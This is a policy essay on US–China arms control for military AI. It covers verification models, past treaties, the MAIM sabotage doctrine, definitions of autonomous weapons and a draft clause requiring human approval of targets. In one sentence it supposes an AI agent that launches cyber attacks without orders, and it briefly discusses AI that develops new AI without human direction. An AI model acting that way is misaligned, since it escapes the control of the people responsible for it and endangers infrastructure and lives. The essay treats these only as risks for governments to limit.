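In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and the other monitors it, over an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes some costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or a build-up of its own arms. The first state can try to arm in secret at a cost k, and λ is the probability that it succeeds in that round. If it fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. The agreement deters secret arming if

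δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight the states give to the next round compared with this one. S is their combined savings from avoiding arms and conflict, and G is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after being punished. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose because its rival either detects the attempt or learns of the new weapons once they exist. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

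A second condition is that the monitored state must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. In the full model, the danger is that the inspector will use the secrets it learns, though the worked example treats their exposure as a fixed loss.

A closed society has more to lose from inspections than an open one, whose press and companies already publish much of what inspectors would find. The example also leaves out this difference, because it treats the two states as equals. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they pressed for inspections, which Moscow resisted.

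A cheater caught late might also keep what it gained, since a state could hardly be made to forget how to train a model. If getting caught were worth 2 instead of 1, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67, and if it were worth more than 3, no amount of inspection would deter cheating. False alarms, which the example and the formal model both ignore, would make an agreement harder to sustain because an honest state might be punished anyway. The example also leaves out companies, third countries and domestic politics. It assumes that governments know the payoffs, but nobody knows what a secret lead in frontier AI would be worth.

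### Evidence for the trade-off

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The Special Security Office had been responsible for hiding the programmes and for protecting Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, nearly all the obstructed visits involved this office or similarly sensitive sites, such as Saddam's palaces. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and Washington was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

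Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. They did so without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscription could quickly enlarge an army. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain feared that they would reveal how few weapons it had and so discredit its promise to defend France.

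Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure includes all arming in those races, whether or not the trade-off caused it. The documents show that officials in each setting worried about the trade-off. They are weaker evidence that the rivals would have reached an agreement without that worry, particularly in the case of Iraq, where Washington also wanted a different government.

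### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same reasoning to technologies that have both military and civilian uses. Almost every technology has both, so they ask more specifically how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also ask how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see. They coded 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

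| | Few uses | Many military and civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships, combat aircraft, artillery: agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements |

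Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand category the "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspections and cannot afford them. Of the five technologies in it, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems. (Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement.)

The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons illustrate the problem. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said it was civilian but could not find a way to prove it. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to check a ban might reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

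In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military would be hidden in its software, and armed forces and companies will use similar systems for so many purposes that access to one could reveal a great deal about others. But AI was not among the technologies they coded. Their rules excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this sort. Their prediction is therefore based on the theory and on analogy with five other technologies.

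Whether a limit can hold depends partly on what it covers. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, which requires large and conspicuous plants, with a ban on making the material into weapons, which takes little space and could be done on many military bases. By the same logic, a limit on very large data centres should be easier to check than a limit on the military use of a finished model. But inspectors cannot tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing, and if they went inside, they might see a company's most valuable secrets.

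The two studies give different explanations for why the superpowers were able to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after a proposed freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the Soviet Union's starting to put its missiles in underground silos while its civilian rockets still flew from open launch pads. American intelligence estimates from 1962 and 1971 support the second explanation, since in the later one analysts distinguished the two kinds of rocket by their design and facilities. But analysts still needed satellites to see those differences, so both changes probably helped.

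Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments create visible differences between military and civilian AI, in a chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A cartel of leading states and companies would require military AI systems to carry watermarks that others could check, or to run on distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. A state that wanted a secret military system would still have an incentive to cheat by leaving it unmarked.

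In their earlier article, Vaynman and Volpe also suggested restricting behaviour instead of capabilities, since other states can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology. But those states can respond only after the damage. Some behaviour also leaves no distinctive effect. The human involvement in military operations that Bessent described after Shenzhen is an example, because a strike that an officer approved may look the same from outside as one that software launched alone.

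### What past agreements can show

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even if some states broke the limit or it lasted only for a time.

In their account, a limit's success depends on whether states want it and whether it is workable. In deciding whether they want it, states weigh the weapon's military value against its horror and the instability it causes. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas but far more useful, so states have kept them and mostly given up gas. A limit is more workable if the line is clear, states can comply in practice and see whether others comply, and only a few states have to agree.

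Complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to restrict how submarines and bombers could attack, but the restrictions collapsed in wartime. The narrow ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held, and it still lets armies use lasers that dazzle an enemy for a moment. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles had complicated rules, but they had only two parties and governed what each side held in peacetime.

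Scharre and Lamberth also found that an agreement's legal status had little or no effect on its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement to control exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has held since 1985. They think states hold back mainly because they fear their enemies will respond in kind. So it is less of a weakness than it may seem that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is only a political commitment. A greater weakness is that neither side can easily see whether the other is keeping it.

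They consider a ban on all military AI impractical, partly because nobody can say exactly what would count as AI, whereas "no gas" was easy to understand. They think states might agree to limit specific uses. For new technologies, they expect rules about a weapon's purpose to last longer than rules about technical details, which soon become outdated as engineering advances.

This record cannot show how often rivals who would benefit from a limit obtain one, because it consists mostly of weapons that somebody tried to restrict. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem by coding technologies whether or not states negotiated over them, though they had to judge how to classify each one. Many of the successes in the record concerned weapons that were not very effective, as Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge, and states might have done without some of these anyway. The favourable conditions also tend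 to occur together. The Cold War missile treaties had two parties, covered peacetime stocks and dealt with objects that satellites could count, so their success does not show which condition mattered most. The record is more useful as a source of conditions to look for in a proposed limit than as a forecast.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. If he is right, Washington and Beijing may find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous AI from others than on limiting their own.

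### Sabotage in place of an agreement

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a doctrine they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a model's training or physically damaging data centres. Every state would expect this, so none would try. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it.

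The argument is that if AI automates AI research, the first state to achieve this might extend its lead until nobody could catch up. A rival that saw this coming would treat it as an emergency and might threaten sabotage rather than give up its power, according to Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out the proposal in its proponents' own words. A project that escaped its makers' control would also endanger other states, giving them a second reason to stop it.

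Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of them later restated their main objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government close to winning the race could ignore the threat, since its rival would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over a data centre.

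Another objection is that sabotage is hard to time. A state must know how far a rival's project has got to stop it before it succeeds, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to find out than the proposal assumes. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs much of the same information as an agreement. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is breaking a limit on training probably cannot tell when to attack the training either, so it may attack too late or attack a harmless project.

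The threat of sabotage could also make inspections harder to negotiate. An inspector who learned where a country trains its best models, and how it powers and protects the buildings, would have a list of targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the threat makes openness riskier for the country being inspected.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the doctrine against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. The threat of sabotage would therefore arise whether or not anyone endorsed it, and governments need measures to make it less dangerous. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the doctrine invites conflict, but it does not solve the problem of knowing when a rival is about to succeed. A state with poor information is more dangerous if it is determined to act.

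*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient instead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people at most valuable tasks.) If the industry could survive an attack and continue its work, a rival would gain less from attacking it. The United States could begin without China's consent and without revealing anything to inspectors. But resilience would not slow the race or make the models safer.

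How much a state could gain by cheating or sabotage depends on how advanced AI would change the military balance. James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that it would allow a state to disarm a nuclear rival in a first strike or to block all of its missiles. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. If he is right, even a state with a large lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power, and the value of undetected cheating in the worked example would be nearer 5 than 9. Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could still provoke an attack.

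### Whether to negotiate at all

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, reminds those who concentrate on verification that the parties have to want an agreement before they can design inspections. Some American analysts think that rivals of the United States generally do not want one. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Washington seeks stability because it benefits from the existing order, while its adversaries want to overturn that order. He concludes that meaningful arms control between them is impossible.

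Coe and Vaynman's model gives reason to think that Trachtenberg's conclusion is too strong. Two states with opposed aims can both save money and avoid danger by limiting an arms race, and neither has to trust the other's intentions if monitoring is good enough. The conclusion would follow if one side valued the race itself more than mutual restraint, and then no inspection could help. Whether China values an AI race that much is a factual question about its leaders that cannot be settled by a general theory of revisionist states.

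Another objection is that a state may not respond when it catches its rival cheating. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security research group, claims that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP 2026). The worked example assumes that the state always responds. If it responded only 60 per cent of the time, the probability of detection would have to be about 0.83 instead of 0.5 to deter cheating. If it responded less than half the time, even perfect detection would not be enough. A government that doubts it will respond would therefore do better to decide its response in advance than to seek more inspections.

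Negotiations may also help a rival before any agreement exists. A trailing state can use them to gain time, for instance by persuading the leader to postpone new export controls. If the talks cover testing, it may learn which dangers the leader's experts have found and how they look for them. These risks are reasons to restrict what officials disclose and to avoid making concessions to secure meetings. They are weaker reasons to refuse a warning channel, which restrains neither side's development and can work with limited information.

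The most serious risk for the leading state is that a limit will end its lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned while announcing a slowdown in September 2026 that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump said the same month that "whoever wins with AI wins". A state that expects to win values the race more highly than its rival does. If the race were worth 2.5 to the United States instead of 1, the United States would accept inspections only if they revealed secrets worth no more than 0.5, and deterring it from cheating would require a detection probability of 0.8, though the same limit might still suit China.

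Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said at a panel that VOA reported on that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A state in that position has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve its rival's lead. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, though he still saw some use in talks.

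A leader can also negotiate for its own benefit. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. American negotiators might, for example, seek limits on the release of open-weight models, where Chinese companies are strongest. Beijing would presumably ask for something in return, and the previous rounds suggest it would be chips.

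Estimates of the shared danger may matter more than any of this. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it hard to take strong action together. Analysts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. If the two leaders came to think that an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster, its value in the example might fall from 1 to −1. Each state would then accept inspections even if they exposed secrets worth up to 4, and a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. A severe AI accident could therefore make both governments willing to accept a limit that neither would accept today, though it could also convince each that the other was to blame.

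## Choosing what to limit and writing it down

In the previous section's worked example, a limit needs little inspection if a state gains little by secretly breaking it. Negotiators can therefore make an agreement easier to keep by choosing a subject on which secret violations would gain a state little. The United States and China have seven main subjects to choose from.

| Subject | What the limit forbids or requires | Who wants it | Main cost | Would a breach show? |
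|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | AI may not decide to use a nuclear weapon | Both governments, since Lima | Small for both | No |
| Autonomous major military action | AI may not start or run a large operation alone | Washington, by Bessent's account; Beijing in general terms only | High for both armed forces | Rarely |
| AI-run cyber attack on critical infrastructure | No use of AI to disrupt power, water or hospitals | Likely victims in both countries | A wartime option for both | The damage would, the use of AI might not |
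| Release of dangerous models | No publication of models above an agreed level of danger | Washington has more reason to | Mostly China's, whose companies publish their best models | Yes, if a company publishes the weights |
| Large training runs | No training above a cap on compute | Some safety researchers | America's lead in compute; China's chance to overtake | In part |
| Automated AI research | AI may not develop new AI without human direction | Some safety researchers | Highest for the leading American companies | Hardly ever |
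| Exchange of testing methods | Each side explains how it tests advanced models | Bessent | Knowledge of dangerous capabilities | Silence would, withholding would not |

### The cost of each limit and the signs of a breach

Governments give up little by banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, because few leaders want to hand that decision to anyone. Some might still be tempted to. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if an American strike killed the leadership, and a government with the same fear might one day prefer software to officers. But if secretly delegating the decision were worth 3.2 in the worked example, against 3 for keeping the limit, a 9 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it, so it matters less that outsiders could not see a breach.

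Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say the Lima statement was also an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the published sentence does not go that far. Negotiators could extend it to cover the information a president relies on when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing that decision as well as carrying it out. Such an extension would require states to give up more, because AI can sort radar and satellite signals faster than people can.

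A limit on autonomous military action would restrict weapons that both sides' armed forces want. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) explains that the command is still only a concept, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The Straits Times also cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. People steer most of those drones, so the figure shows the value of drones more than the value of autonomy. But an enemy can jam the radio link between pilot and drone, and a drone that finds its own target does not need that link.

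Washington has already refused a similar limit from one of its own suppliers. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot, Claude. The dispute suggests that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using AI in fully autonomous weapons. It does not prove that Washington would refuse the same limit in an agreement with Beijing, because the dispute was partly about who may set limits.

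Defining banned cyber attacks by their use of AI may do more harm than good. In 2015, a UN group of experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed on a voluntary norm against deliberately damaging another state's critical infrastructure. But in 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American power, water and transport networks to prepare for a conflict, which Beijing denied. A victim can see that its power grid has failed but struggles to prove who was responsible. If the limit covered only AI-run attacks, the victim would also have to prove that the attacker used AI. Negotiators would do better to define the offence by its target and damage. A clause on AI could then cover the new problem of an agent that attacks without orders, by obliging its home state to stop it and help the victim.

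A limit on releasing dangerous models would be the easiest to police, because anyone can download an open-weight model, test it and show both governments the result. The parties would have to agree beforehand on the test and on the score above which a company may not publish. A government that secretly gave a closed model to a friendly hacking group would leave no such public evidence. The limit would mostly hurt Beijing, which would give up a successful way of winning foreign users and would probably want something in return.

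An equal cap on training runs would remove most of the American advantage in compute. It would also stop China from overtaking the United States by using more compute. Satellites could find the large data centres but could not show what the centres were computing.

Of the seven limits, a ban on automated AI research would be the hardest to check. Engineers use the same AI tools to write ordinary software and to design the next model, and the difference between helping a researcher and replacing one is a matter of degree. Only insiders or company records could reveal a breach. If automated research lets the leader pull further ahead, this limit would also create the strongest temptation to cheat, so it would need the best detection.

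A limit on releases is therefore the most promising addition to the Lima statement, provided Washington is willing to accept the sacrifices it requires.

### Which testing methods rivals can share

Exchanging testing methods would forbid nothing, but each side might give away secrets by describing how it tests models. Bucknall and 21 colleagues assessed four areas of technical safety work. They asked whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, benefit the rival more than one's own side, expose other national secrets or let a partner do harm. For instance, a partner might hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

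| Area | Difficulty of cooperation | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification, such as ways to confirm how much compute a developer used | Lower | It mostly confirms what a party already claims, though a partner could hide a backdoor in the tools |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Lower | They record what both sides already know, though states may bend standards to their own advantage |
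| Infrastructure, such as shared computers for safety research | Higher | Partners could misuse it or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Higher | They can reveal how to get the most out of a model, and sensitive facts about the danger under test |

Bessent's proposal thus falls in one of the two harder areas. To find out the most harm a model can do, testers use prompts and tools that bring out its best performance. Some of these techniques improve a model for every purpose. One example is the instruction to "think step by step", which developers have since built into some models. A numerical test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants a model with that skill a way to measure progress. A realistic test of cyber attack may require knowledge of a country's own networks.

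Bucknall and colleagues see much less danger in sharing tests of whether a model produces false or biased content, research on making tests reliable (for example, by keeping their questions out of training data), and methods for assessing the systems that monitor a model in use. But governments worry more about cyber attacks and biological weapons, where sharing tests is riskiest.

In a safer first exchange, each side would tell the other which dangers it tests for, how long before release it tests for them and who can stop a release, but would keep the test questions and techniques to itself. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive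 facts about the weapons.

The team ranked the areas by judgement rather than measurement, and deliberately left out the benefits of each. A negotiator can use the ranking to rule out dangerous exchanges, but not to tell which of the safe ones would prevent an accident.

### What rivals build instead

States that accept a limit tend to compete in whatever it leaves out. In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that froze missile launchers for five years. On land, the United States could have 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618. At sea, the limits were 710 launchers on 44 American submarines and 950 on 62 Soviet ones. The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carried.

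The agreement did not limit warheads, and since 1970 the United States had been deploying missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target. By 1975 it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, which counted as 550 launchers but carried 1,650 warheads. It also put 496 Poseidon missiles, with about 10 warheads each, on 31 submarines. The Soviet Union followed, and later versions of its heavy SS-18 missile carried 10 warheads each. With 308 SS-18 silos, that made 3,080 warheads, and American planners came to fear that these could destroy most of their land-based missiles in a first strike. Each side had proposed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970, but on terms the other would not accept. The Americans demanded inspections on Soviet soil, while the Soviet proposal allowed further flight tests.

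Fifty years before SALT I, the Washington Naval Treaty had pushed competition in a less dangerous direction. It capped the total weight of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the navies began building cruisers up to that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a cap, but the London treaty of 1930 limited heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

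Cruisers were cheaper and weaker than battleships, so the naval treaty reduced the cost and danger of the race even though it was incomplete. Multiple warheads, by contrast, made each launcher permitted under SALT I more dangerous. A cap on training compute would probably work more like SALT I. Companies would try harder to train models efficiently, to train them on the outputs of stronger models and to give finished models more computing time for each task, all of which is harder to see than a large data centre. A limit on releases would lead companies to keep their most dangerous models closed, which would at least let them withdraw a model later.

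The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted every missile launcher of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them. The treaty never entered into force, though both governments said for some years that they would respect its limits. An AI agreement could similarly count any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous, even if its owner promised not to use that mode. This rule would be harder to verify, because each side could watch the other's missile tests, but nobody outside would notice a software update that added an autonomous mode.

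### "Involved", "major" and "military action"

The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen has no public text, and journalists drew different rules from the same interview. The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, wrote that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, from Bloomberg, wrote that AI should never take major military actions autonomously. TechRadar's headline said that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. An officer who let AI choose a minor target on its own would break the Reuters rule but not the other two.

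Bessent said humans should be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this means that the AI decides and a person takes some part. The person might choose each target, or watch a screen and be able to stop the attack. On a loose reading, it might be enough that someone wrote the software or gave the general order. Requiring humans to "decide" would be much stricter than requiring them to be "involved".

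In a limit on "major" attacks, "major" could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the importance of the target or the risk of escalation. A single drone that sinks a patrol boat is minor by the first measure but could still start a war. A state could also divide one large attack into a hundred small ones to avoid the limit. Commanders also have to apply the word before an attack, when they do not know how much damage it will do.

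The term "military action" does not specify who is acting. Intelligence agencies carry out many cyber operations, and hired hackers carry out others. China's coastguard answers to the country's military leadership, while the US coastguard is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security, so the same manoeuvre near a disputed reef might be military action for one country and police work for the other. It is also unclear whether the term covers jamming a radar.

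### American and Chinese policy on autonomous weapons

Neither government can adopt a ready-made definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have not agreed on one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the same lack of agreement.

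The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by early September) and to review it every year. The 2023 definitions still apply unless the update changed them.

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

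The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but most need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. All weapons the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify the level. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approval as an autonomous one, much as SALT II counted missile types. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on its owner's intentions and, for some homing missiles, on the tactics crews use. A foreign inspector could not determine either by examining the weapon.

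American officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the forces use autonomous capabilities. But the directive's definition covers weapons that attack without further action by an operator. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", though "critical" raises the same questions as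 "major".

China set out its position in July 2022, in a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It described an unacceptable autonomous weapon by five characteristics:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
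- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon must meet all five conditions to fall under this definition. An army would hardly want such a weapon, and international law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban using this definition would require China to give up almost nothing.

The same paper is stricter about acceptable weapons, which may be highly autonomous but which people must be able to suspend at any time. A missile that seeks out and attacks only radars but cannot be recalled is therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Negotiators could make more use of the requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon, because American policy comes close to it. The White House memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Under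 the directive, a weapon that cannot keep to its commander's limits of time and place must stop or request further instructions from an operator.

### Three test cases

Suppose a commander releases 200 drones over a valley with orders to destroy any tank of a certain model, and each drone picks its own target. In a second case, a warship's crew switches on an automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for approval. In a third, an AI system plans a cyber operation against 600 computers that control a rival's military fuel supply, and an officer approves the list in ten minutes, or one second for each target.

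| Case | "Humans involved in any military decisions" | "No major operation launched without a human" | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | China's 2022 definition of unacceptable weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm | Unclear: a person released the drones but did not choose the targets | Allowed | Autonomous, so it needs senior approval | Not unacceptable if people can recall the drones |
| Missile defence | Forbidden, unless switching it on is enough | Allowed | Exempt from senior approval while an operator supervises | Not unacceptable, since the crew can switch it off |
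| Bulk-approved cyber operation | Allowed | Allowed | Does not apply to cyber capabilities | Not covered, since it carries no lethal weapon |

The strictest reading of Bessent's words would forbid the missile defence, which is the least worrying of the three and something no navy would give up. All four rules would allow the cyber operation, in which the officer exercised almost no judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing part of this gap by classifying the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. That would bring AI planning for drone and missile strikes under the rules for weapons, but the directive excludes cyber capabilities, and that would have to be changed separately.

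### A tighter clause

A clause that handled the three cases better might read as follows:

1. Before either party attacks the other's forces, territory or critical infrastructure, by weapons or by cyber means, a named officer shall approve each target or each distinct group of targets.
2. The officer shall have enough time and information to reject any single target or group.
3. The attacking party shall be able to stop the attack at any time, or shall set limits of time and area at which the system stops by itself.
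4. Paragraphs 1 and 2 do not apply to defence against incoming missiles, drones and other uncrewed objects while a person supervises the system and can switch it off.
5. These duties apply to armed forces, intelligence services and anyone acting on their orders. Each party shall keep a record of every approval for ten years.

The clause does not need the words "involved" and "major". It would allow the drone swarm against a particular column of tanks but not against every tank of one model in the valley. It would allow the warship's gun but forbid someone from approving 600 targets at a glance. Both governments could present it as an extension of their own policy, since it takes the distinct group of targets from the American directive and the power to stop an attack from the Chinese paper. It covers only their attacks on each other, so both would remain free to use autonomous weapons in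 other wars.

A clause banning drones that hunt for a whole class of target would hamper the United States and China most in a war over Taiwan, which both are preparing for. Each would want such drones there because radios would be jammed and hundreds of ships and launchers would be moving. The clause would also protect American forces near the island better than Taiwan's own, because Beijing would not accept Taiwan's forces as those of another party. If Washington tried to name them in the clause, the talks would probably end.

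The parties could still dispute what counts as "enough time". A fixed minimum of 30 seconds for each target would be easy to check in the records, and approving the 600 computers would then take five hours. But 30 seconds may be too long when the target is a moving missile launcher, and a decision about a hospital's power supply may need more. The party under suspicion would also supply the records, and could falsify them.

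The clause is also much longer than the principle Bessent described, and Scharre and Lamberth found that simple bans last better than rules with exceptions. Leaders can agree on a principle at a summit partly because it leaves these questions open. The two governments could instead keep the principle as their joint statement and put the details into their own military rules. Washington could do this during its yearly review of Directive 3000.09, publish its text, and ask Beijing for a matching one.

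## Choosing two-party talks, three-party talks or a wider forum

Which states need to join an agreement depends on what it limits. American and Chinese companies train almost all of the most capable models, so a limit on frontier models could work for some years with only two parties. A limit on autonomous weapons would need more, because Russia, Ukraine, Israel, Turkey and others build military drones, and a drone that picks its own targets does not need a frontier model. Adding a party extends the agreement to another state that could do harm, but it usually also gives another government the chance to refuse.

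| | Two parties | Three parties, with Russia | Wide forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Leaders can agree in a day | Leaders can agree in a day if the text is thin | Years |
| Secrecy | Each side trusts one rival with what it reveals | Each side trusts two | Poor in open session, so the hard bargaining moves to private rooms |
| Legitimacy | Low among states left out | Low among states left out | High |
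| Coverage | Nearly all frontier models, but few of the drone makers | Adds Russia's nuclear weapons and drones, but no frontier developer | Potentially every developer and user |
| Power to block | Either party | Any of the three | Any member under consensus; nobody under majority voting, but opponents can ignore the result |

A large membership alone makes consensus hard. If each state had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, two states would both accept it 98 per cent of the time, but 128 states would all accept it only 28 per cent of the time. Real objections are not independent, and their likelihood varies by state. Most states have little at stake in a given weapon, while the few that make it object to far more than 1 per cent of texts. A wide forum's prospects therefore depend mostly on whether those few have a veto.

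### The summit of Trump, Xi and Putin

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They talked for about 70 minutes, according to National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*. Their joint declaration, reprinted in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), has four points. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to produce more refined petroleum, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

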